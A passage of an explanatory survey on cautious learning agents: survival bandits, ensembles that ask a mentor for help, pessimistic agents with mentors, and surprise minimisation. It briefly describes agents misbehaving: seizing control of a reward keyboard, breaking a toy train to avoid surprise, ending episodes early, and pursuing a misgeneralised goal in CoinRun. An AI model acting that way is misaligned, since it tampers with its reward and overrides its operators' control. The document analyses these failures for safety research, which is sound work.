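Ambiguity aversion doesn't reliably make an agent more patient either. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, by Auster, Che and Mierendorff, studies an agent that judges its options by the worst case and decides how long to collect information before taking an irreversible action. Compared with a Bayesian agent, it tends to collect too much information when its uncertainty is modest, and it may stop too early when its uncertainty is high.

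### The threat of being stopped

Sometimes a mistake would end the agent itself. A trading program, for example, stops when its money runs out. Theorists call these problems survival bandits. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and if the budget reaches zero, it can't act again.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out how this threat changes the behaviour of an agent that only maximises its expected total reward. In their main example, an AI assistant can ask a user for more detail, give a moderate answer or a very detailed one. The rewards measure the user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if the running total falls to zero. If the total is 10, a loss of 100 counts as only 10 to the agent, because it can't lose more than it has.

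| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

If this is the last round, the agent gives the very detailed answer, the only one that could leave the user 100 worse off. If many rounds remain, it asks for more detail, because losing the user would also mean losing the value of the later rounds. As a rough estimate, suppose the rest of the conversation is worth $V$ if the user stays, whatever the agent does now. Asking is then worth $1 + V$ and the very detailed answer $9 + 0.95V$, so asking is better once $V$ is above 160. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' full calculation, the agent stops choosing the very detailed answer between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, it ignores the threat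 and gives the moderate answer, which has the highest true average.

The same agent is therefore cautious, reckless or neutral depending on its budget and the time left, though the probabilities never change and the agent knows them all. No fixed $\lambda$ would reproduce this behaviour. The agent's caution also protects its own future rewards rather than the user. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing in the last round, because the agent would still count it as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward a safe alternative instead. Here, that means raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9.

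The agent in the model knows all the possible outcomes and doesn't have to learn anything, so the model doesn't cover surprises. But it shows that a designer can't rely on an agent's fear of being stopped to prevent harm that outlasts the agent.

### Which caution irreversibility justifies

Irreversibility justifies caution in proportion to the loss that nobody could later make good, which is different from how uncertain the agent is. Suppose a delivery robot's models' predictions differ as much about whether an unfamiliar street is quicker as about whether an unfamiliar cleaning fluid is safe to pour down a drain. An uncertainty penalty discourages both actions equally, even though nobody can recover the fluid once it reaches a river, while a wrong turn loses the robot a few minutes and improves its later choices. If there is a 10% chance that the street saves two minutes on each of the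 next 1,000 trips, trying it once gains 200 minutes on average and risks perhaps ten.

Giving up on an option for good is also an irreversible decision. In the hot stove example, most of the learners who abandoned the better option did so after one trial, and they then gathered no evidence that could correct their estimate of it. When an agent would lose little by making another trial, Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping options open supports making one, as Ni and colleagues' neutral agent did when it tested the new arm for a few pulls.

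For agents that learn while acting, the fifth premise is most plausible when a single mistake could do more harm than the agent could ever make up for and a safe option exists. It usually fails when losses are small and the agent will face the same choice many times. A penalty based only on uncertainty can't distinguish these cases, and the agent may not be able to either. For example, if nobody has told the robot that the drain leads to a river, pouring the fluid away looks like another low-risk experiment.

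## Recognising unfamiliar situations and asking for help

A robot that doesn't know where a drain leads could ask someone before it pours cleaning fluid into it. But it will ask only if it notices that the situation is unfamiliar, and the answer will help only if it comes from someone who knows that the drain leads to the river. The third and fourth premises cover these two conditions. They require that the agent's measured uncertainty is high where the bad surprises are, and that the agent has a secure option, such as asking.

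### Trained on digits, tested on clothing

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an agent could discover a safe option for itself. They trained agents on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with eleven possible actions for each image. Ten actions stood for the digits 0 to 9, and each earned a reward of 1 if it matched the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earned 0.25. The researchers thought of it as asking for help, but the agents were given only its number. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing, such as an ankle boot, and gave no further rewards.

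Someone who had played this game only with digits would probably choose the eleventh action for a boot. An ordinary learner, which estimates each action's reward with a single neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate, chose it less than 2% of the time. The network extrapolates from digits to boots, and if even one of its estimates for the other ten actions is above 0.25, the agent won't choose the eleventh. The same action on the same image always gives the same reward, so all of the agent's uncertainty is epistemic and risk aversion wouldn't help.

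Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks on the same digits, each from a different random starting point. They combined it with a method from 2012 called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, which improves a policy in rounds:

1. Draw $N$ networks from the ensemble, each of which predicts the reward for every action on every image.
2. Calculate what the current policy would earn under each network's predictions.
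3. Keep the $k$ networks under which it would earn least.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that do better under those $k$.
5. Repeat with new networks.

If $k$ equals $N$, the policy does well on average over the ensemble, like a Bayes-neutral agent's policy. If $k$ is 1 and $N$ is large, the method comes close to the maxmin rule. The most robust policy in the experiment used the worst one of 20 ($k = 1$, $N = 20$).

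The researchers trained policies in two ways, searching either for the networks that were worst for a single image or for those that were worst on average across all the new images. The table shows how often the most robust policy chose the eleventh action.

| New images | Judged on a single image | Judged across all images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |

On single images, the ordinary learner asked for help about 2% of the time for clothing and 1% for letters. Caution did little harm to performance on familiar images. All the policies still labelled 96–99% of new digits correctly, and the most robust one asked for help with at most about 2% of them.

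The difference between 89% and 29% arises because errors average out across pictures. Suppose that for each picture of clothing, each of 20 networks independently has a 60% chance of predicting a reward of 1 for guessing a particular digit, and otherwise predicts 0. For a single picture, at least one network will almost certainly predict 0, so guessing has a worst case of 0 and the agent asks for help. Across 10,000 pictures, each network's average prediction is about 0.6, and even the lowest of the 20 averages is about 0.59, so the agent guesses every time. A designer who wants an agent to be careful in each unfamiliar case should therefore apply the worst-case rule to each case separately.

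When the most robust policy didn't ask for help with a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as an *s* that resembles a 5 or an *o* that resembles a 0. The networks had not been trained on any letters, but they gave similar outputs for these, so there was no disagreement to trigger a request for help. An ensemble could mistake a bottle of solvent for a similar-looking bottle of water in the same way, which would be more dangerous than misreading an *s*.

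### Caution without a help button

In a second task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues removed the eleventh action and made some guesses riskier than others. Guessing the digit $a$ earned a reward of $a+1$ if it was right and $-(a+2)/9$ if it was wrong. Guessing 0 could therefore gain 1 or lose 0.22, and guessing 9 could gain 10 or lose 1.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every guess has an average reward of −0.1, but lower digits have smaller losses. The more robust policies chose lower digits when shown clothing.

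A third task added a help action that gave a reward of 0.05 if a signal in the input showed that help was available, and −1.22 if it wasn't. When shown clothing, the robust policies asked for help much more often than the other policies if it was available, and chose low digits if it wasn't.

The last task was a driving game on a grid, with a two-lane road between ditches. The agent earned 1 point for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each ditch space it drove over, and lost twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they could also appear on the road. Agents that weren't robust almost always drove at full speed. The more robust the policy, the more slowly the agent drove and the less often it hit anything. Nothing in training showed that hitting an obstacle on the road was bad, but some of the networks had generalised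 from collisions in the ditch, and a robust policy gives weight to those networks.

Even so, the researchers warn that a policy robust to epistemic uncertainty is cautious only if it is uncertain about the right things. In the first task, the robust policy chose the eleventh action because the networks' predictions of its reward agreed. Training favours networks with small weights, and the simplest way to predict a constant reward is to ignore the image and always output 0.25.

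The networks needed enough data to learn this. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, more robust policies didn't ask for help more often. With 10% of the digits, they did ask more often, and the difference was larger than with the full set.

The agent's confidence in its secure option is therefore an extrapolation too. None of the networks had been trained on rewards for asking about clothing. If help had been useless for clothing, they would still all have predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking. The third task avoids this problem only because a signal shows when help is available, and the agent has learned from digits what the signal means. In all of these tasks, the agent also knew exactly how its actions would change its surroundings and was uncertain only about rewards.

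### Learning whether novelty is bad

An agent can recognise that something is new and still have no reason to avoid it. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, is an early example. The agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and that evidence is weak for anything the designer didn't have in mind. When the agent first meets a lava tile, it becomes uncertain about the tile's reward. But Rohin Shah points out in a comment on michaelcohen's forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that the expected reward is still 0. The designer has to add risk-averse planning to make the agent avoid the lava.

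Suppose an agent estimates that crossing the tile is equally likely to be worth −10 or 10, and that going round it is worth −1. A Bayes-neutral agent crosses the tile, while an agent that follows the maxmin rule goes round it.

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, let an agent learn its attitude to novelty from experience. They trained an ensemble of 20 agents to choose between urns that held red marbles worth −1, white ones worth 0 and green ones worth 1. They then trained a second agent to choose using only the average and spread of the ensemble's value estimates. Some of its urns also contained blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble. Finally, they tested the second agent on urns with yellow marbles, which were new to both it and the ensemble.

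The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles. The second agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had been worth −1, and preferred those urns if blue marbles had been worth 1 or 2. In a similar experiment, agents walked around a room and collected marbles, with grey ones as the novelty. The agent with bad experiences of novelty picked up fewer grey marbles, but also slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because it had to steer around more obstacles.

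In the urn tasks, the researchers deliberately hid the marbles from the second agent. If it had seen them, it could have learned that blue is bad instead of that disagreement is bad, and it would then have learned nothing about yellow.

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the trained agents as no longer Bayes-optimal. But a Bayes-neutral agent would make the same choices if its prior were that rewards are usually low when the ensemble disagrees.

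A designer can test the second and third premises together by putting the agent in many new situations where mistakes do little harm and checking whether disagreement predicts losses. The result will carry over to real use only if the new situations there resemble those in the test, because an agent trained on harmless novelty would learn to seek out novelty even when it is dangerous.

### Asking after the mistake

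The yellow marbles were easy to detect because their colour was visible to the ensemble. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that missed the only change between training and testing, the position of a coin. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach the coin, which was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing. In testing, the agent often jumped over the coin and ran on to the right-hand wall. It had learned to run right, which in training had the same result as looking for the coin.

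The researchers let this agent hand over control, one step at a time, to an expert trained on levels where the coin had been moved. They tried five rules based on how unsure the agent was about its next action, such as asking when its most likely action had a low probability. Over 1,000 levels, all five did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better.

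Trinh and colleagues then used a separate program to detect unusual observations. The program did better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Even then, it did only about as well as asking for help at random.

To find out why, they trained two further programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, which a designer normally couldn't do. The program given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. This suggests that the agent's internal representation left out the coin. In training, the agent could win by running right, so it didn't need to detect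 the coin.

No measure of uncertainty can respond to a change that the agent doesn't represent. Trinh and colleagues didn't test ensemble disagreement, but it would probably fail here for the same reason. If every agent in an ensemble had learned to ignore the coin, they would all agree to jump over it. Nabail and colleagues suspected a related problem with their robot arm's measure of uncertainty.

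The third premise therefore held for boots and yellow marbles, but not for letters that look like digits or for coins in the wrong place. Whether it holds depends on what the agent had to pay attention to in training, and the designer can't tell that from the size of the penalty.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the paper behind michaelcohen's post of the same name, approach the problem from the other end. They assume that the agent can represent everything that matters, and ask what it should then do. Their agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, and who can act in its place. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

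1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far.
2. It collects the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward over those models is highest. This is the maxmin rule, with a set that changes as the agent learns.
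4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the answer exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, it lets the mentor act. It also does so whenever its worst-case value is 0.

Suppose the agent gives three world-models probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third. The new action is worth about 0.83 on average, so a Bayes-neutral agent would take it. If $\beta$ is 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's agent considers all three models and prefers the familiar action. If $\beta$ is 0.9, it considers only the first two and prefers the new one. Now suppose the agent with $\beta = 0.95$ calculates that the mentor would earn 0.7, and the random amount is equally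 likely to be anything from 0 to 2. It then lets the mentor act with probability 0.1.

The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, $w(\mu)$ the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ a positive constant that depends on $E$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

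The proof compares the true model with a second model that is identical until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0 for ever. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The ratio of the second model's probability to the true model's therefore stays at its prior value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model stays in the set. Any policy that would immediately cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or lets the mentor act.

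The designer doesn't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. The designer only has to know roughly how much computation a program would need to check whether $E$ had happened, and give the agent every world-model within that limit. Unlike the maxmin agent in the construction project, Cohen and Hutter's agent is aware of every event within the limit, because its world-models include a doomed twin for each one.

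This protection requires extreme pessimism. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both one in 1,000, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of avoiding $E$ only if $\beta$ is at least 0.99999999. More complicated events need a still higher $\beta$, although letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise the probability the agent assigns to the true model. The theorem also covers good events, so the agent is equally reluctant to do something beneficial for the first time, such as curing a disease.

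Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. It can do this without trying anything new, because both actions have precedents.

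The results depend on strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models. The agent must be able to compute with all of those models, which no real computer could do in general. The mentor must be safe, because the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing $E$. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up.

In the forum post, michaelcohen doubts that the agent would be very useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. It might need to observe a great deal before it started to act, and might never do much better than a human. Practical approximations might also lose the safety guarantee.

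He thinks moderate pessimism could still prevent some disasters. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If it considered only the second hypothesis, it might seize control of the keyboard to ensure the right keys are pressed. If it considers both, seizing control has a low worst-case value, because the operators would be dissatisfied. Satisfying them works under both hypotheses, since satisfied operators will press the right keys.

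### How often the agent has to ask

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues replace the world-models with similarity between situations. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to survive all $T$ rounds with nearly the same probability as the mentor. It never learns how risky its actions were, but it can assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in situation $x'$, taking it in situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two, where $L$ is a constant.

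That assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause one in the worst case. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. Each wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, and chooses wrongly there half the time. It therefore makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

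The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm learns to predict what the mentor would do, and asks at random moments to check. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose in a similar enough situation. The predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how bad each mistake can be. As $T$ grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrink towards zero.

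An agent might survive by doing nothing useful, so survival alone can be of little use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to reward. They show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe, whatever form it takes, must also end up in situations about as good as those the mentor would have reached. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though the agent starts with no knowledge and some of its mistakes may be irreversible.

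If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The table gives this as a share of all steps, leaving out constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten numbers, the share wouldn't fall to 1% until the agent had taken $10^{44}$ steps. These are upper limits, and an agent that started with recorded examples might need far fewer questions. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would be of little use to an agent that had to compare images point by point.

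The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to put the two spots far apart. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The CoinRun agent had no such detector. An agent that doesn't represent the coin would treat a level with the coin in the middle as close to one with the coin at the end.

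### When a question is worth its price

Each question takes up some of the mentor's time. In the digit task, an agent that asked always got a reward of 0.25 and gave up the chance of 1. Trinh and colleagues left the penalty for asking out of their agent's rewards because it varies so much between applications, and instead compared methods that asked equally often.

A designer who knows the price can compare it with the benefit. Suppose a serious mistake costs $D$, the agent would make one with probability $p$ and the mentor with probability $m$, and a question costs $c$. Asking is worthwhile if

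$$(p - m)\,D > c$$

If a mistake costs 500 dollars and the agent errs 1% of the time but the mentor only 0.2%, asking the mentor costs 1 dollar and reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 4 dollars. If the mentor also errs 1% of the time, asking doesn't reduce that loss, however uncertain the agent is.

A Bayes-neutral agent with accurate estimates of these quantities would ask at the right times without an uncertainty penalty. The penalty is useful when the agent underestimates its chance of error, as the single network did when it treated a boot as a digit. But the mentor is often uncertain too, so a penalty that makes the agent ask about everything unfamiliar will send it to people who know no more than it does.

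What the agent asks for also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only watches for danger may not recognise a complicated plan that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into such a plan alone. Their agent therefore lets the mentor choose the action instead of asking for approval. This keeps the agent close to things that people already do, which offers some protection if those things have turned out well. It doesn't protect against dangers in ordinary practice, such as burning coal, which a mentor might well have recommended to an Icelandic planner in 1904.

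Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if there is no mentor who is almost always safe. That amounts to choosing Grant and Quiggin's secure rule before the agent starts work. It may be too late to choose that rule once the agent is working. A self-driving car that meets something unfamiliar at 100 kilometres an hour can't wait for an answer, and stopping in its lane may be more dangerous than driving on. Such an agent needs a fallback that its designers have prepared, such as keeping enough distance from the car ahead to slow down gradually.

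## Preferring predictable situations

A penalty on unpredictability may remain even after the agent has learned enough for a penalty on ignorance to disappear. The penalty on unpredictability makes the agent avoid a dice game it understands completely, but not an unexplored hotel floor with the same layout as all the others.

Researchers usually measure unpredictability by surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent had assigned to what happened. With natural logarithms, every roll of a fair die has a surprise of log 6, or about 1.79. An event the agent was certain of has a surprise of zero. The average surprise under a distribution is its entropy.

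### An agent rewarded only for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent with no other reward. They took the idea from biology, since living things have to maintain stable conditions for themselves in a world that keeps disturbing them. In surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, each episode goes as follows:

1. The agent clears its record of past states.
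2. It fits a probability distribution $p_\theta$ to the states it has recorded so far, where $\theta$ stands for the fitted numbers.
3. It acts, reaches a new state $s'$, and receives the reward $\log p_\theta(s')$.
4. It adds $s'$ to the record and returns to line 2.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The agent observes $\theta$ as well as the state, so it can learn to accept a surprise now for a more stable future.

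In the game Tetris, falling blocks pile up unless the player completes rows, which then vanish. Here $\theta$ is the fraction of time that each cell of the board has been full. Suppose four cells have each been empty 90% of the time. Together they contribute $4\log 0.9 \approx -0.4$ to the reward if they are empty at the next step, and $4\log 0.1 \approx -9.2$ if a block fills them. By completing rows, the agent keeps the board close to how it has looked so far. Berseth and colleagues' agents also learned to play the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and to escape from enemies in a maze.

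*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) compares this agent with one that seeks surprise because the sign of its reward is reversed. Neither agent received any reward for the task itself.

| Game | If the agent does nothing | Agent that avoids surprise | Agent that seeks surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | The board fills up | Survives to the 200-step limit | Fails to survive consistently |
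| Butterflies on a large grid | They keep moving at random | Catches them | Avoids them |
| Maze with nothing moving in it | Nothing changes | Stands still | Reaches the exit |

In Tetris, avoiding surprise was a better learning signal than the game's own reward. This works because disorder builds up unless the agent acts, and the actions that prevent it are the ones a good player would choose. In the maze, no policy is less surprising than standing still, which produces the same state at every step.

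Even where the method works, the reward does not inherently favor survival. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an agent can improve its total by ending the episode early. At −2 per step, an agent that survives 100 steps totals −200, but one that dies at step 10 totals −20. Berseth and colleagues found agents doing this and had to use a "god mode" in which the agent couldn't die. The pessimistic agents in *Survival Instinct* had the opposite incentive, because they expected the worst from anything after the end of a record.

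The reward also penalises change that the agent can predict perfectly. Suppose a toy train circles through four positions. The agent's record gives each position a probability of about one quarter, so the agent receives a penalty of log 4, or 1.39, at every step. If the train breaks, the penalty soon falls to almost nothing. The agent therefore has an incentive to break the train, as the robot in Shah and colleagues' experiment did under the rule against change. An agent penalised for errors in its forecasts instead would have no reason to break it.

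### The dark room

The agent standing still in the maze is an example of an older problem. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to minimise free energy, a quantity that is never less than their surprise. The obvious objection is that animals trying to avoid surprise would find a dark, empty room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

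Hunger alone doesn't explain why an agent that prefers predictable situations would leave a dark room. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein's point that hunger there is easy to predict, since it gets worse and worse and then one dies.

Artificial agents hide in dark rooms when they can see only part of their surroundings. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) put agents in a 15-by-15 grid with an empty room and a room containing five moving particles. Each agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and could stop a particle permanently by tagging it. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

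Rhinehart and colleagues solved this by rewarding the agent for stable beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts out of view. A moving particle makes those beliefs less certain even when the agent can't see it, so hiding no longer helps. This agent searched for the particles and stopped them, but an agent rewarded only for gaining information found the particles and watched them without interfering.

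Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. The entropy $H(s)$ of the sensations $s$ alone is low in a dark room, but the relevant quantity is $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with a model $m$ of the world. An animal whose model includes food, light and company finds the dark room very surprising and leaves, while an animal that evolved in caves may stay. Friston admits that this account leads to a tautology, that dark-room agents exist only if they can exist, and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

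### Goals under another name

The reply works only if experience can't change the relevant expectations. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to being fed and 0.01 to being hungry, and never revises these numbers. Every hungry hour then has a surprise of 4.6 and every fed hour only 0.01, so the agent looks for food. Berseth and colleagues' agent would revise the numbers, so after 99 hungry hours out of 100, the surprise of being hungry would be close to zero.

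A designer can turn any reward function into expectations of this fixed kind. If there are finitely many states and state $s$ has reward $R(s)$, let

$$p(s \mid m) = \frac{e^{R(s)}}{Z}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log p(s \mid m) = R(s) - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\log Z$ is the same for every state, an agent that minimises its surprise under $m$ over a fixed number of steps chooses the same policy as one that maximises $R$. A reward of 2 for being fed and 0 for being hungry becomes probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the designer swaps the two numbers, the agent starves itself to avoid surprise. The instruction to avoid surprise therefore doesn't determine what the agent will do until somebody supplies the expectations, and supplying them amounts to choosing its goals.

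Sun and Firestone reach a similar conclusion about the human mind. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark had argued that people leave the dark room because they make optimistic predictions, such as that they will be well fed. In reply, Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies every nutrient. The room meets all of the body's expectations, but most people would still want to leave. Friston and his colleagues could add expectations of seeing friends and going on hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants, so the explanation would still rely on desires.

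Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that their account makes no essential distinction between goals and predictions, but they think it still explains how people acquire goals and when they give them up. That may be a good defence of a theory of the brain, but it doesn't help a designer who hoped to avoid specifying goals.

Treating goals and predictions as the same thing also causes trouble when an agent expects something bad. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks friends to prevent it. If people acted to make their predictions come true, this person would drink more. A designer can avoid the problem by storing forecasts and preferences separately, but that brings back the ordinary distinction between beliefs and desires.

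In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a different reason for an agent to leave the room. They argue that an agent that wants to reduce its errors over the long term has reason to explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how long the long term is. A designer can set its length with a discount factor, but an agent that can stay in the room forever has no later errors to reduce.

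A designer can add a preference for stability to an agent that already has specified goals. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) tested this in a simulation of energy pricing, where steady consumption is useful in itself. The best results came from adding a reward for low surprise, with a weight of about 0.12, to the ordinary reward, and energy use became more consistent.

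### Agents that both seek and avoid surprise

Since avoiding surprise fails in the maze and seeking it fails in Tetris, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between them. Before each episode, an upper confidence bound rule picks one of the two rewards. Afterwards it receives the feedback

$$f = \frac{|H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}|}{H_{\text{random}}}$$

where $H_{\text{agent}}$ is the entropy of the states in that episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions would typically produce. If random actions give an entropy of 10, avoiding surprise gives 6 and seeking it gives 12, the feedback is 0.4 for avoiding and 0.2 for seeking, so the agent learns to avoid surprise.

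The agent sought surprise in the maze and avoided it in Tetris, and did well in both. On the large butterfly grid, it caught more than half of the butterflies. But on a small grid, where random movement already caught most of the butterflies, it settled on seeking surprise and learned to avoid them. The feedback measures how much the agent can influence the entropy, and that influence may be unrelated to the task. In simplified versions of *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, agents trained on the score had about the same entropy as agents that acted at random, so entropy was a poor indicator of how well an agent played.

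Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching between rewards gives the learning algorithm a moving target. They also note that Friston's reply to the dark room problem isn't available to an agent without built-in preferences. Their own agent has a single objective:

$$\text{information gained} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{irreducible surprise}$$

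The information gained is the expected surprise minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked. The table applies this to a coin toss, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and base-2 logarithms.

| Coin | Expected surprise | Irreducible part | Information gained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and the agent knows it | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely, never tossed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
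| The same coin after one toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent seeks out the untested coin and avoids the fair one, although both tosses are equally hard to predict. This is more sensible than penalizing all surprise, because it distinguishes epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In practice, Furutanpey and Dustdar couldn't use ensemble disagreement to measure the information gained, because their networks agreed almost perfectly whether or not there was more to learn. They instead used a bonus that shrinks as the number of past visits grows. They tested the agent only in two 10-by-10 grid environments, a maze and a butterfly game, and left detailed comparisons with other methods for later.

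### Predictable to whom?

An agent that prefers predictable surroundings need not be predictable to the people around it. Conversely, a lift's surroundings are unpredictable, since anyone might press a button at any time, but its passengers find it very predictable because it goes to whichever floor they choose.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) rewards this second kind of predictability. The method trains a model to predict each of the agent's actions from its previous action and the states immediately before and after. It then adds a small multiple of the logarithm of the action's predicted probability to the ordinary reward. The lift would score well, because its movements are easy to predict from the buttons pressed.

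The table compares their agents with agents trained by soft actor-critic, a standard method without this term, on six simulated robots. It gives averages over 20 training runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Task | With the predictability term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 robot, walking | 137 ± 19 | 85 ± 17 |
| Hopper, standing | 920 ± 19 | 683 ± 114 |
| Walker, walking | 972 ± 2 | 962 ± 7 |
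| Cheetah, running | 842 ± 31 | 811 ± 36 |
| Humanoid, walking | 479 ± 52 | 317 ± 93 |
| Quadruped, walking | 918 ± 26 | 738 ± 93 |

The predictable agents had higher averages on every task, though the difference was small for the walker and within the margin of error for the cheetah. They also coped better with changes to the robot's body. When its mass increased by 50%, they kept 80% of their reward, while the others kept 73%. When the researchers added noise to the robots' sensors or movements, the advantage almost disappeared, falling to about one percentage point at the strongest noise.

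Walking suits this method because a good gait is repetitive. You et al. acknowledge that the method could harm performance in a game like poker, where a predictable player loses. Their experiments don't show that people would find the robots easier to predict, because the prediction model is given the state after each action, which a bystander trying to anticipate the robot can't see.

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) instead penalises the entropy rate, which is how surprising each new state is, on average, to someone who knows the previous states and the agent's policy. The toy train receives no penalty because its next position is certain. But the entropy rate includes randomness in both the agent's choices and its surroundings, so an agent could lower it by making either more regular.

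### When people are the source of the surprise

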